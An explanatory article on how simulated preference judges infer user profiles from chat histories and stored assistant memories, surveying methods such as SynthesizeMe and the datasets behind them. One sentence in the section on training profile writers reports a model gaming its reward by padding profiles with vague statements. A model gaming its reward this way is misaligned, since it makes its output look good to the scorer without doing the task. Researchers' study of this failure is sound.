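# Inferring user profiles from chat history and memory for simulated judges

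## What is a simulated judge, and why infer the profile it uses?

A simulated judge is a language model that predicts which response a particular user would prefer, so that developers can train or test an assistant without asking that user each time. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a cover letter and gets two competent drafts, one with four short paragraphs and a plain opening, and a warmer one that fills a page and explains a gap in her CV. A judge that has no information about her can only pick the draft that people in general tend to like. A simulated judge also receives a description of her, perhaps a summary of earlier conversations in which she cut every draft by half, and uses it to predict which draft she would send.

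Generic judges came first. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, presents them as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would be very costly to collect. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that receives a request, one or more responses, and an instruction to choose or to score. A *reward model*, usually trained on many human choices, gives a response a single number. Either can become a simulated judge once its input includes something about the user. In *EpiPersona* (2026), for instance, the prompt lists pairs of responses from the user's past with the user's choice in each, and the judge predicts which of two new responses that user is more likely to choose. Earlier choices in a prompt are *past examples* (papers call them demonstrations). In *PrefIx* (2026), the prompt instead contains a written description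 of the user, or *profile*, which many papers call a persona, and the judge predicts the score from 1 to 5 that this user would give.

Researchers test these judges on *preference pairs*, which each contain two responses to one request and a label for the one the user preferred. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the labelled response, and random guessing scores 50%. This measure leaves out cases where the user has no preference. To handle them, the judge in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) first predicts whether the user prefers either response, and predicts which one only if it predicts a preference.

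### The formal picture

Write $R_u(x, y)$ for the value that user $u$ places on response $y$ to request $x$. Nobody observes this function. In the set-up of Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, researchers see only the sign of a difference:

$$\ell = \operatorname{sign}\big(R_u(x, y_1) - R_u(x, y_2)\big)$$

The label $\ell$ is $+1$ when the user prefers the first response and $-1$ when she prefers the second. Let $H$ be her *history*, the record of her past conversations, ratings and actions. A procedure $f$ turns the history into a profile, $p = f(H)$, and the judge $J(x, y, p)$ estimates $R_u(x, y)$. The judge gets a pair right when $J(x, y_1, p) - J(x, y_2, p)$ has the same sign as $\ell$.

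Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the scores measure *how much* the user prefers one draft. The label also doesn't record why the user chose a draft. If the applicant picks the short letter, it might be because of its length, its tone or because it doesn't mention the gap in her CV. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution, and a profile is in effect a guess at the user's reasons.

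Errors can enter at $f$, which may drop something important or invent a trait, and at $J$, which may misapply a good profile. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) divides the task in the same way for recommender systems. It first condenses a user's past ratings into a profile, then conditions a judge on that profile to score new items.

### How scores train an assistant

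Preference optimisation is the step that turns a judge's scores into changes in the assistant. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, started from requests in real conversations. For each request a model wrote 64 candidate responses, and a reward model that also received the user's profile scored them all. The top candidate became the "chosen" half of a preference pair ($y^+$) and the bottom one the "rejected" half ($y^-$). Training then pushed up this quantity, averaged over users and requests:

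$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)$ is the probability that the assistant in training produces response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the training responds to each pair. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one than it is under the frozen copy. This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method, with the profile added to the input. The user never sees the 64 candidates and contributes only the history behind the profile, so if a mistake in the profile or the scoring leads to the wrong choice, training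 treats that choice as her own.

### WildChat, Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Most of the public research draws on three datasets, and their gaps explain a good deal about what researchers can and cannot test.

WildChat contains real conversations but no ratings. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to collect the transcripts, and released 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users didn't need an account, so their conversations are linked mainly by a hashed IP address, a scrambled form of their internet connection's address. The release has 204,736 of these, or about five conversations per address. Some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, and people on a shared network can have the same one, so a "user history" from WildChat may contain only part of one person's conversations or combine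 those of several people. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied a later release, WildChat-4.8M. They removed addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, and still advised caution about any result at the level of the individual. They also compared the data with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat-4.8M greatly overrepresented expert "power" users and contained a lot of templated, automated traffic.

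Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, records the user verdicts that WildChat lacks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) dates the site to May 2023 and reports over 3 million votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and then votes for one, calls it a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, present it as a platform for ranking models, and it holds little data on each person. The portion that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, around two and a half each. They filtered for users with at least five preference pairs, for requests that leave room for personal taste, and for pairs on which five generic judges disagreed, which left 131 users.

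PRISM adds the users' own account of what they want. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Each participant first rated the importance of various qualities in an AI's responses, wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave, and described their own values. They then had up to about six conversations, some on any topic and others on personal values or something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Four rated answers make six preference pairs, which helps explain why the median user has 22 pairs in the selection by Ryan and colleagues, compared with 7 for Chatbot Arena. Those 22 pairs come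 from a median of five conversations, and many concern the same request, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The models were also told to stay within 50 words, which is not typical of ordinary assistant use.

### Why infer a profile at all

An alternative is to train a reward model on the applicant's own ratings of drafts, but one user usually provides too few. Ryan and colleagues put the typical amount at 5 to 15 preference pairs per user. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM and found stable differences between people in how much they reward features such as length, but a median of six conversations per person was too little to estimate individual weights well. The hope is that a language model can infer more from the same few data points by drawing on its general knowledge about people.

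Outside studies, people rarely rate an assistant's responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that users of a coding assistant inside Google gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 dislikes across 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. They suggest this is because pressing the button does almost nothing for the task at hand, which seems right. It also means that the few users who press it may not be representative of the rest.

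Estimates of how often people give written feedback depend heavily on how feedback is defined. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, under 4%, contain feedback. Jin and colleagues used a model to classify the messages in WildChat and labelled 26.5% of them as renewed attempts with feedback. This figure counts messages instead of conversations, and it includes any message that refines or clarifies the original request. In most of these messages the user simply asks again, so someone must infer what was wrong with the first answer. Outright praise made up 1.25% of messages. Only about 41% of WildChat conversations go beyond a single exchange, so most contain no follow-up.

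Asking people to describe their preferences once, in a settings page, may not produce an accurate profile. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants, and several had trouble describing what they wanted. One said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives". Sixteen interviews is a small sample, but PRISM allows a larger test because its participants stated their priorities before they rated anything. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between those priorities and the reasons people later gave for their choices. Chen and colleagues examined which textual features were associated with higher ratings. The strongest association was with length, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation, although the survey had never mentioned it. Participants who called a quality more important gave barely more weight to the textual feature meant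 to capture it, with an average shift of 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This does not show that people are ignorant of their own tastes, because their stated priorities did line up with their ratings when Chen and colleagues measured a quality by how other participants perceived each model. For example, people who value factual answers favour models that others perceive as factual. But a stated priority is too abstract to settle a choice between two particular texts. Consistent with this, *Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo predicted about 57% of PRISM users' choices when given their self-descriptions and stated preferences.

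Concrete remarks in conversation were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more, which is a decent reason to read the history. But Chen and colleagues detected a request for brevity from only 7% of participants, and a request for more length or detail from 24%. Their detection rules missed many indirect requests, so the true shares are higher, but many users may still have made no explicit remark, and their profiles would have to be inferred.

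In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and found that they viewed systems that ask for preferences openly more favourably than systems that infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

### From message to observation to inference

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observations from inferences, which the word "profile" tends to blur. In its example, Alice asks a language model to help draft an email to her manager requesting sick leave. An *observation* is a fact that a message states directly, such as that Alice wants sick leave or that she has a manager. An *inference* is a conclusion that the model draws from observations and that no message states. Alice hasn't mentioned her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her state of health,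 but a model with general knowledge of workplaces can plausibly guess all three.

In the example, the software first extracts the observations that the user wants help editing a sick-leave note, that she can send a client handoff tonight, and that she woke up with a fever again. From these it infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. It also infers that she may have an ongoing health problem. Each inference keeps a link to the observations and messages behind it. Under Monteiro and colleagues' distinction, the observations correspond to what assistants store as *memories* for reuse in later conversations.

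Anyone can check an observation against the message it came from, but checking an inference requires asking the user or seeing enough of her later choices to test it. The 78% is the model's own estimate. The word "again" in one message is weak evidence of an ongoing health problem. Inferring a lasting trait from such weak evidence is called *overgeneralisation*, and it can happen in a judge's profile too. Suppose the applicant's history contains a single request to cut a cover letter to half a page. That observation is accurate, but a judge would apply the inference "prefers brief writing" to her next two drafts, and the inference would be wrong if the employer had set the half-page limit.

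## How is a user profile built from past conversations?

The procedure used to build a profile partly determines whether the profile contains a mistake like "prefers brief writing". Procedures differ in what they take from the chat history and whether they test a conclusion before a judge relies on it.

### Summarising the whole history

In the simplest procedure, a language model reads the user's entire history and writes a one-paragraph profile, such as "Is looking for work in logistics, prefers short drafts in plain language." The recommender method in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* begins with a summary of this kind.

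Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, give two reasons to summarize a user's history instead of giving the judge the raw history. Active users accumulate hundreds or thousands of interactions, which the model would have to process again for every request, and models tend to miss relevant material in the middle of a very long prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding the user's history to a reward model's input made it perform worse than giving it no history. The benchmark therefore also tests a "planner", a separate model that turns the history into a short list of criteria for the current request, which the reward model then uses to score the answers.

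Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, a system that simulates Chinese-speaking users, report that summarizing a conversation in a single pass often gives an incomplete or generic profile. To improve the profile, one model plays the user it describes and another plays the assistant. A third model compares the simulated conversation with the real one and rewrites the profile to reduce the difference. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. For example, if the simulated applicant thanks the assistant for every draft but the real one only ever wrote "shorter", the third model adds a line about this to the profile. But each profile is built from one session and compared with that same session, so a closer match is weak evidence that the profile will fit her next conversation.

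A profile written from a complete conversation can also reflect the assistant's behaviour. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whom an annotator labels "easily frustrated" after reading a support log. If the assistant's unhelpful answers caused the frustration, the label would mislead anyone testing a better assistant. The paper is about simulated users, but simulated judges have the same problem. A safer profile for judging a response uses only conversations from before that response, and describes how the user tends to react instead of how one conversation ended.

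### Extracting a list of attributes

A list makes it possible to check and discard conclusions one at a time. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extract *attributes*, which they define as stable statements about a user that hold across contexts, such as "user prefers bullet-points". Their procedure takes in one WildChat user's conversations and puts out a list without near-duplicates:

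1. Split any conversation longer than 50,000 characters into chunks of at most that length.
2. For each chunk, have a model (Llama 3.3 70B) list attributes of the user, each with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. Only the user's own messages count as evidence.
3. Discard every attribute with a confidence below 0.4.
4. Convert the rest into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together, and group attributes whose similarity reaches about 0.7.
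5. Keep one attribute per group, the one nearest the group's centre, and combine the confidences, with a discount for evidence that comes from related sources.

For the applicant, the output might include "is applying for jobs" at 0.95, "prefers short drafts" at 0.7 and "has a gap in employment" at 0.5.

The 0.4 cut-off is lenient. The prompt defines 0.3 to 0.59 as "weakly implied or uncertain" and tells the model to be exhaustive, so many weak guesses are kept. Zhang and colleagues describe the cut-off as a coarse first pass, since the confidences are the model's own estimates. They chose the similarity threshold by trying four values and inspecting the results. At 0.7, almost no duplicates remained, though the procedure occasionally merged two distinct attributes.

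A later check, which has a larger effect, uses a small classifier trained on human judgments to flag attributes that the conversation doesn't support. The extraction model then revises them. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. As a baseline, Ryan and colleagues tested a much simpler extraction method meant to imitate ChatGPT's memory. A model writes one to five insights after each conversation, and the judge receives all of them, with no confidence scores or merging.

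Summaries and attribute lists need only the user's messages. Some histories also contain choices between responses, which are more direct evidence of taste.

### The attribution problem

A choice between two responses leaves the user's reason open. Ryan and colleagues group the possible reasons into content (what a response tells the user) and presentation (its style, format and length). A little algebra shows why even many choices may not settle the matter. Suppose that the value of a draft to the applicant is a weighted sum of its length, its warmth and how specific it is. When she chooses one draft over another, all that follows is

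$$w_{\text{length}}\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{warmth}}\,\Delta_{\text{warmth}} + w_{\text{specific}}\,\Delta_{\text{specific}} > 0,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the chosen draft's level of a feature minus the rejected draft's, and each $w$ is how much she cares about that feature. Suppose that the chosen draft is shorter and cooler, and equally specific. The inequality holds if she dislikes length and is indifferent to warmth. It also holds if she dislikes warmth and is indifferent to length. More pairs help only when the features come apart. If every long draft in her history is also a warm one, a thousand pairs would leave the question open.

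Different models can write conflicting profiles of the same user. Ryan and colleagues print the profiles that ten models wrote for one PRISM participant, whose conversations covered a kale salad, a television series about Wrexham and organised religion. Llama 3.1 8B described someone who puts practicality above "overly detailed responses". From the same choices, Llama 3.3 70B described someone who "appreciates detailed and practical information". A judge choosing between a short and a long recipe would get opposite guidance from these two profiles.

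One response to the problem is to keep several possible explanations. *From Weights to Words* (2026) prompts a model to imagine a large, varied group of people choosing between two items, and to list several short, general preferences that could lead someone to each side. The prompt excludes judgments of quality, such as one film having better acting, because they are not differences in taste. *PERSONAJUDGE* instead gets the reason from the person by including the evaluator's own retrospective reasoning in its past examples, along with data on how they used the interface. That is probably the best evidence available, but it requires effort from the user, and the PRISM results suggest that people's accounts of their own preferences are only loosely related to what they choose.

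Even a correct reason may apply only once. The prompts in *EpiPersona* have the model separate stable preferences from "dynamic" ones that belong to the current situation, with headings such as values, style and immediate intent. Under such a scheme, the employer's half-page limit would count as a requirement of that one cover letter rather than a trait of the applicant.

### SynthesizeMe: testing explanations against choices

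SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, generates possible reasons for a user's choices and keeps those that help predict other choices. It turns a user's preference pairs into a written profile and a few past examples. The pairs are split in time order, with the earliest 50% used for training ($\mathcal{D}_u^{\text{train}}$), the next 20% for validation ($\mathcal{D}_u^{\text{val}}$), and the last 30% held back to test the finished judge.

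A subroutine called Bootstrap does the guessing:

```
Bootstrap(training pairs, context):
    kept = empty set
    for each pair (request, response 1, response 2, user's choice):
        reasoning, guess = model(request, response 1, response 2, context)
        if guess equals the user's choice:
            add (reasoning, pair) to kept
    return kept
```

The model has to reason about what this user might like and make a guess before the procedure compares that guess with the user's real choice. The method uses Bootstrap twice.

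**Step 1: find useful reasoning.** Bootstrap runs $n = 10$ times on random subsets of the training pairs, with no context about the user ($\varnothing$). Each run gives a different set of retained reasoning. The method puts each set into a judge's prompt, measures the judge's accuracy on the validation pairs (Eval), and selects the best run:

$$\underset{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}}{\arg\max}\ \text{Eval}\Big(\text{Bootstrap}(\mathcal{D}_u^{\text{train}}, \varnothing)_i,\ \mathcal{D}_u^{\text{val}}\Big)$$

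In step 2, a model receives the winning set, $\mathcal{R}^*$, and an instruction $\Theta$ on how to write a profile, and produces the profile $\pi$ in a single call.

**Step 3: select past examples.** Bootstrap runs another $m = 10$ times, now with the profile as context, and the method again keeps the run that best predicts the validation pairs:

$$\underset{j \in \{1,\dots,m\}}{\arg\max}\ \text{Eval}\Big(\text{Bootstrap}(\mathcal{D}_u^{\text{train}}, \pi)_j,\ \mathcal{D}_u^{\text{val}}\Big)$$

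The judge's prompt then contains $\pi$ and the examples from the winning run. (According to one sentence in the paper, the method rejects the reasoning that *improves* validation accuracy, but this looks like a slip, since both formulas select for the highest accuracy.) On Chatbot Arena, these prompts raised the accuracy of a language-model judge by up to 4.4 percentage points.

An optimiser chose the instruction $\Theta$. It generated 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of sample profiles, then ran 30 trials to find the combination whose profiles most improved a judge's predictions for PRISM users. Some of the chosen instructions are odd. The one for Llama 3.1 8B has the model imagine that it is a detective on an eerie case. The one for Llama 3.3 70B has the model acknowledge the user's struggles with "pessimism and hopelessness" and their wish to create positive change. That presumably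 fitted someone in the training data, but the instruction is used for every user. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile of the kale-salad participant mentions their views on "creating positive change", which seems to repeat the instruction's wording. The search rewards only prediction, so it won't necessarily remove a false line that doesn't lower the score.

### Seven choices, worked through

Suppose the applicant has made seven choices, the median for the Chatbot Arena users that Ryan and colleagues selected. A 50/20/30 split gives about four pairs for training, one for validation and two for the final test.

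| Pair | Request | She chose | She rejected | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decline an invitation | Two plain sentences | A paragraph of apologies | Training |
| 2 | Explain notice periods | Four lines | A page with headings | Training |
| 3 | Summary for a networking site | Long, with named results | Short, with general praise | Training |
| 4 | Thank an interviewer | Short and plain | Long and effusive | Training |
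| 5 | Answer a question about salary | Long, with figures | Short, with encouragement | Validation |
| 6 | Write a cover letter | Four short paragraphs | A warm full page | Test |
| 7 | Follow up with a recruiter | Two warm paragraphs | One plain line | Test |

In step 1, one run draws pairs 1, 2 and 4. With no information about her, the model guesses that she would like the page with headings in pair 2, because many people would. The guess is wrong, so pair 2 is dropped, while pairs 1 and 4 stay with reasoning such as "this person likes short messages". A judge given this reasoning wrongly picks the short answer in pair 5, so the run scores 0 out of 1.

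Another run draws pairs 1, 2 and 3, and pair 2 drops out again. The reasoning for pair 1 is that she wants a refusal without padding, and for pair 3 that she prefers facts to praise. A judge given these two explanations picks the answer with figures in pair 5, so this run scores 1 out of 1 and wins.

In step 2, the model writes: "Wants concrete content and dislikes filler and effusive language. Accepts a longer answer when the extra length carries information." In step 3, this profile helps the model guess pair 2 correctly, because the page with headings mostly repeated itself. The winning run keeps pairs 2 and 3 as past examples.

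The finished judge correctly predicts the applicant's choice of cover letter in pair 6, but in pair 7 it picks the plain line when she chose the warm paragraphs. In pairs 1 and 4, the warm response was also the padded one, so the model couldn't distinguish a dislike of warmth from a dislike of padding, and it inferred that she disliked both.

The example also shows that a single validation pair does little to filter out bad explanations. If a judge guessed at random and the ten runs were independent, the chance of at least one run getting the pair right would be $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%, so a useless explanation would nearly always pass. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs, with about four used for validation, which lowers the chance that at least one random run gets them all right to 48%. These figures are rough because runs on the same few pairs aren't really independent, but for users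 with short histories the validation step offers much less protection than its place in the algorithm suggests.

Step 1 is also biased toward typical choices. Without context, the model guesses what it would expect of people in general, so Bootstrap keeps the reasoning for the user's expected choices and discards it for unexpected ones, like pair 2. The implementation reduces this bias by allowing up to four extra pairs without reasoning, and step 3 gives a discarded pair another chance. But the profile's author may still see the least evidence of what makes the user unusual.

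### Revising propositions as evidence arrives

SynthesizeMe writes its profile in one go, whereas the General User Model described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating its profile. It takes in a stream of observations, such as screenshots, notifications or emails, and maintains a collection of *propositions*, which correspond to the inferences of Monteiro and colleagues. Each proposition is stored with a confidence, a rate of decay, the reasoning behind it and links to the supporting observations. Monteiro and colleagues adapted the system to exported ChatGPT histories.

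When an observation arrives, one module checks that the user would be comfortable with the system recording it. A model then explains how the observation relates to the user, writes a proposition, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Next, the system retrieves older propositions on the same subject. A keyword search gives each old proposition a relevance score $r$, which the system reduces with age:

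$$\tilde{r} = r \cdot e^{-2\alpha t}$$

Here $t$ is the proposition's age in days and $\alpha$ is its decay rate. Another model then labels each retrieved proposition as identical, similar or unrelated to the new one. Finally, a model rewrites the related propositions using all the evidence and gives them new confidences.

In one example, the system had the proposition that the paper's first author periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with confidence 6. It then recorded a new proposition, also with confidence 6, that he had messaged such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition was that he "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10. A second piece of evidence should raise confidence in the original statement, but the revision also broadened that statement from a habit while writing to a general trait, and a broader claim needs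 more evidence. This step can therefore overgeneralise even when every observation is correct. Confidence can also fall. A proposition at zero stays on file, but searches leave it out by default.

The decay setting suits an assistant that tracks what someone is working on today better than a judge of their lasting tastes. If the lowest decay score corresponds to $\alpha = 0.1$, a proposition loses three quarters of its relevance in a week and nearly all of it in a month, unless new evidence renews it. Decay can be switched off, which would suit such a judge better.

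To test the system, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people feed it their last 200 emails and mark a sample of the resulting propositions as accurate or not. Participants marked 76% of the full system's propositions as accurate, compared with 73% for a version without retrieval and 74% for one without retrieval or revision, so the extra modules made no clear difference to accuracy. They did improve the confidences the system stated. The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.17 for the full system and 0.36 without retrieval. Stating 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the version without retrieval, and stating 76% every time would score 0.18, almost the same as the full system. Participants also marked as accurate every proposition that the full system gave its top confidence, which is better evidence than the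 Brier score that its confidences carry information.

One participant found that the system had attributed an interest to them based on a phishing email. Chat histories also contain text the user didn't write, such as pasted documents and job adverts. Zhang and colleagues count only the user's messages, which excludes the assistant's words but not text the user pastes in.

### Training models to write better profiles

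All of these methods use general-purpose models to write the profile. Work from 2026 instead trains models for the task. The main difficulty is defining what makes a profile good without asking each user.

Ju and colleagues take a good profile to be one that predicts what the user does next and could belong to nobody else. Their system, BUMP, hides a later item from the user's history and has a model write a profile from the 15 items before it. A small judge model then does two ranking tasks. Given the profile, it ranks the hidden item against eight items from other users. Given the hidden item, it ranks the user's profile against eight other users' profiles. If the correct answer comes at rank $r$, the reward is

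$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r + 1)},$$

which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward profiles more likely. The two tasks guard against different faults. A profile that would fit almost anyone does badly when it has to compete with other profiles, and one full of unique but useless detail does badly at prediction. Without a limit on length, a model learns to cheat by padding the profile with broad statements until any item seems plausible, so long profiles incur a penalty.

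On LaMP, a benchmark of personalised classification and writing tasks, BUMP matched or beat commercial models and earlier methods that need labelled examples. Its measure of profile quality suits a simulated judge less well, because it rewards facts that distinguish a user from other people. If the applicant likes short drafts, as many people do, that fact hardly distinguishes her from eight others, so the training gives little reward for it. Her work in logistics distinguishes her much better but does little to predict which of two drafts she would send.

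Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, reward the link to evidence directly. Their data are searches, clicks and purchases, and the output is a set of several profiles for each user:

- A model condenses each day's actions into short "intent memories", each describing one thing that the user was trying to do.
- Another model reads two to four weeks of these memories and sorts them into groups. For each group it writes a label and some descriptions, and lists the memories that support them.
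- A scoring procedure rates each profile on whether its memories resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, whether they support the label, and whether the text goes beyond them. It also penalises groups that are too small or too large, and sets of profiles that leave out more than 30% of the memories.
- A variant of DPO then makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Trained on only 500 users per dataset, the models produced better profiles by these measures than much larger general models, including GPT-5.1. Their profiles also better predicted what users did in the following week. The prediction result is more persuasive because it rests on real behaviour, whereas language models scored support and truthfulness. Choi and colleagues did not ask the users to check the profiles, and a profile can match the logs but still be wrong about the person.

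### What form should the profile take?

The methods leave the judge with quite different objects.

| Form | Readable | Portable to another judge | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | Yes, though facts and guesses run together | Yes | By rewriting it; the source of a sentence is often unclear |
| Attribute list | Yes, item by item | Yes | By editing or deleting one item |
| Several profiles per user | Yes, each with its own evidence | Yes, if the judge can tell which one applies | One at a time |
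| Past examples | Yes, but the reasons may be missing | Yes, at the cost of a longer prompt | By removing an example; the judge may still misread the others |
| Numerical vector | No | No | Only through new choices or retraining |

Ryan and colleagues found that profile prompts built with one model usually helped another, and that even fairly weak models could write useful ones for stronger judges. Keeping several profiles per user helps when a person's tastes depend on the task. If a user wants short letters but long, detailed recipes, a single-paragraph profile has to blur the two preferences or spell out the exception.

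The numerical vector needs more explanation, because it works without any description. In PAL, one of the methods that Ryan and colleagues compared with their own, training produces a few "prototypes" $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_K$, each a list of numbers that stands for a typical pattern of preference. A user is a mixture of them, with weights that sum to 1:

$$\mathbf{a}_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbf{p}_k$$

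The score of a response is the dot product of $\mathbf{a}_u$ with the response's own vector, which is large when the two point the same way. Ryan and colleagues used $K = 2$, so a user's whole profile is one free number, her position between two prototypes. A judge can estimate this number from very few choices, but it has no meaning outside the model that learned the prototypes, so the applicant would have no basis for objecting to a value such as 0.37.

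Researchers can label such vectors afterwards. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) takes each learned dimension of preference, samples ten choices from the five users closest to it, and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 name the dimension, with results such as "conversational & natural" and "direct & structured". These names make the vector easier to discuss, but they are another model's guess at what the numbers mean, and changing a name does not change any score.

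Text is easier to correct, as long as the correction reaches everything the judge uses. Shaikh and colleagues let users edit, delete and add propositions, and the system treats their feedback as a new observation. SynthesizeMe gives the judge both a paragraph and past examples. If the applicant deleted "dislikes effusive language" from the paragraph, the prompt would still contain any example whose stored reasoning includes the same point.

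## What do assistants' stored memories add?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already store notes on the people who use them, so a developer building a judge for the job applicant could give it her assistant's notes. Whether this would work depends on what the notes contain.

Assistants carry information between conversations in three ways. A *saved item* is a short note, such as "is vegetarian", that stays on a list until the user or the assistant changes it. An *automatic summary* is text the assistant writes from many past chats and keeps revising. With *retrieval*, the assistant searches old conversations and adds relevant passages to the current prompt. Only saved items and summaries are memories, since retrieval uses the chat history itself.

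### How the main assistants remember, as of late 2026

| Assistant | Saved items | Automatic summary | Retrieval from past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A list of single memories, now the "legacy" option | Yes, revised continually in the background | When it is likely to improve a response |
| Claude | Short files, one per topic, updated during the chat | Only in an older version that a few organisations still use | On paid plans, with links to the chats it finds |
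| Gemini | Instructions that the user asks it to save | "Personalized insights" generated from past chats | When past chats could help with the answer |

ChatGPT's memory has moved from saved items towards summaries. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that picks out useful context from past chats without being asked. In 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the whole memory system on this process. Once the trip is over, the process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, although OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details that still affect responses.

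Claude's memory changed in August 2026, as Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) reported. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. Now it adds topics to memory while the user is still chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, her next conversation starts with the new date. Searching old chats is a separate feature that users can turn off on its own, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains.

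Gemini separates what the user asked it to save from what it infers from her chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives few details about the form these inferences take. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether the saved instructions, past chats or data from connected apps such as Gmail could help with the answer.

### What 2,050 memories contained

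The companies explain what memory is for, but they don't publish the memories. The best public evidence of what they contain comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The users had requested their own records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them to research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

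In these records, ChatGPT saved a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", which then logged a confirmation. The researchers searched for these confirmations and traced each one back to the message in which ChatGPT called the tool, which contains the text of the memory, and to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations, from 65 of the 80 participants. ChatGPT saved something after about 9% of the user messages in those conversations.

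This part of the method is solid because it relies on the software's own log. But the tool also updates and deletes memories, so some of the 2,050 entries may be versions of the same memory. The method also covers only saved memories, not ChatGPT's background summaries, which now matter more.

**Who creates them.** Dash and colleagues report that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries on its own initiative. They base this on a keyword search, which found an explicit request in only 84 of the user messages that triggered an entry. The search terms they list, such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", are all English. Since 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in other languages, the search may have missed requests in Italian or German. Correcting for this probably wouldn't change the result much. If the English-speaking participants accounted for half of the entries and all 84 requests,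 about 92% of their entries would still have been created without an explicit request.

**Psychological content.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled 52% of the entries as describing a mental state. It used seven categories from research on how people understand one another's minds, including emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, and checked its own labels in a second pass. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, agreeing with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time. These figures overstate how reliable the labels are for rarer categories, because annotators who always answered "no" to a category found in 2% of entries would agree almost perfectly.

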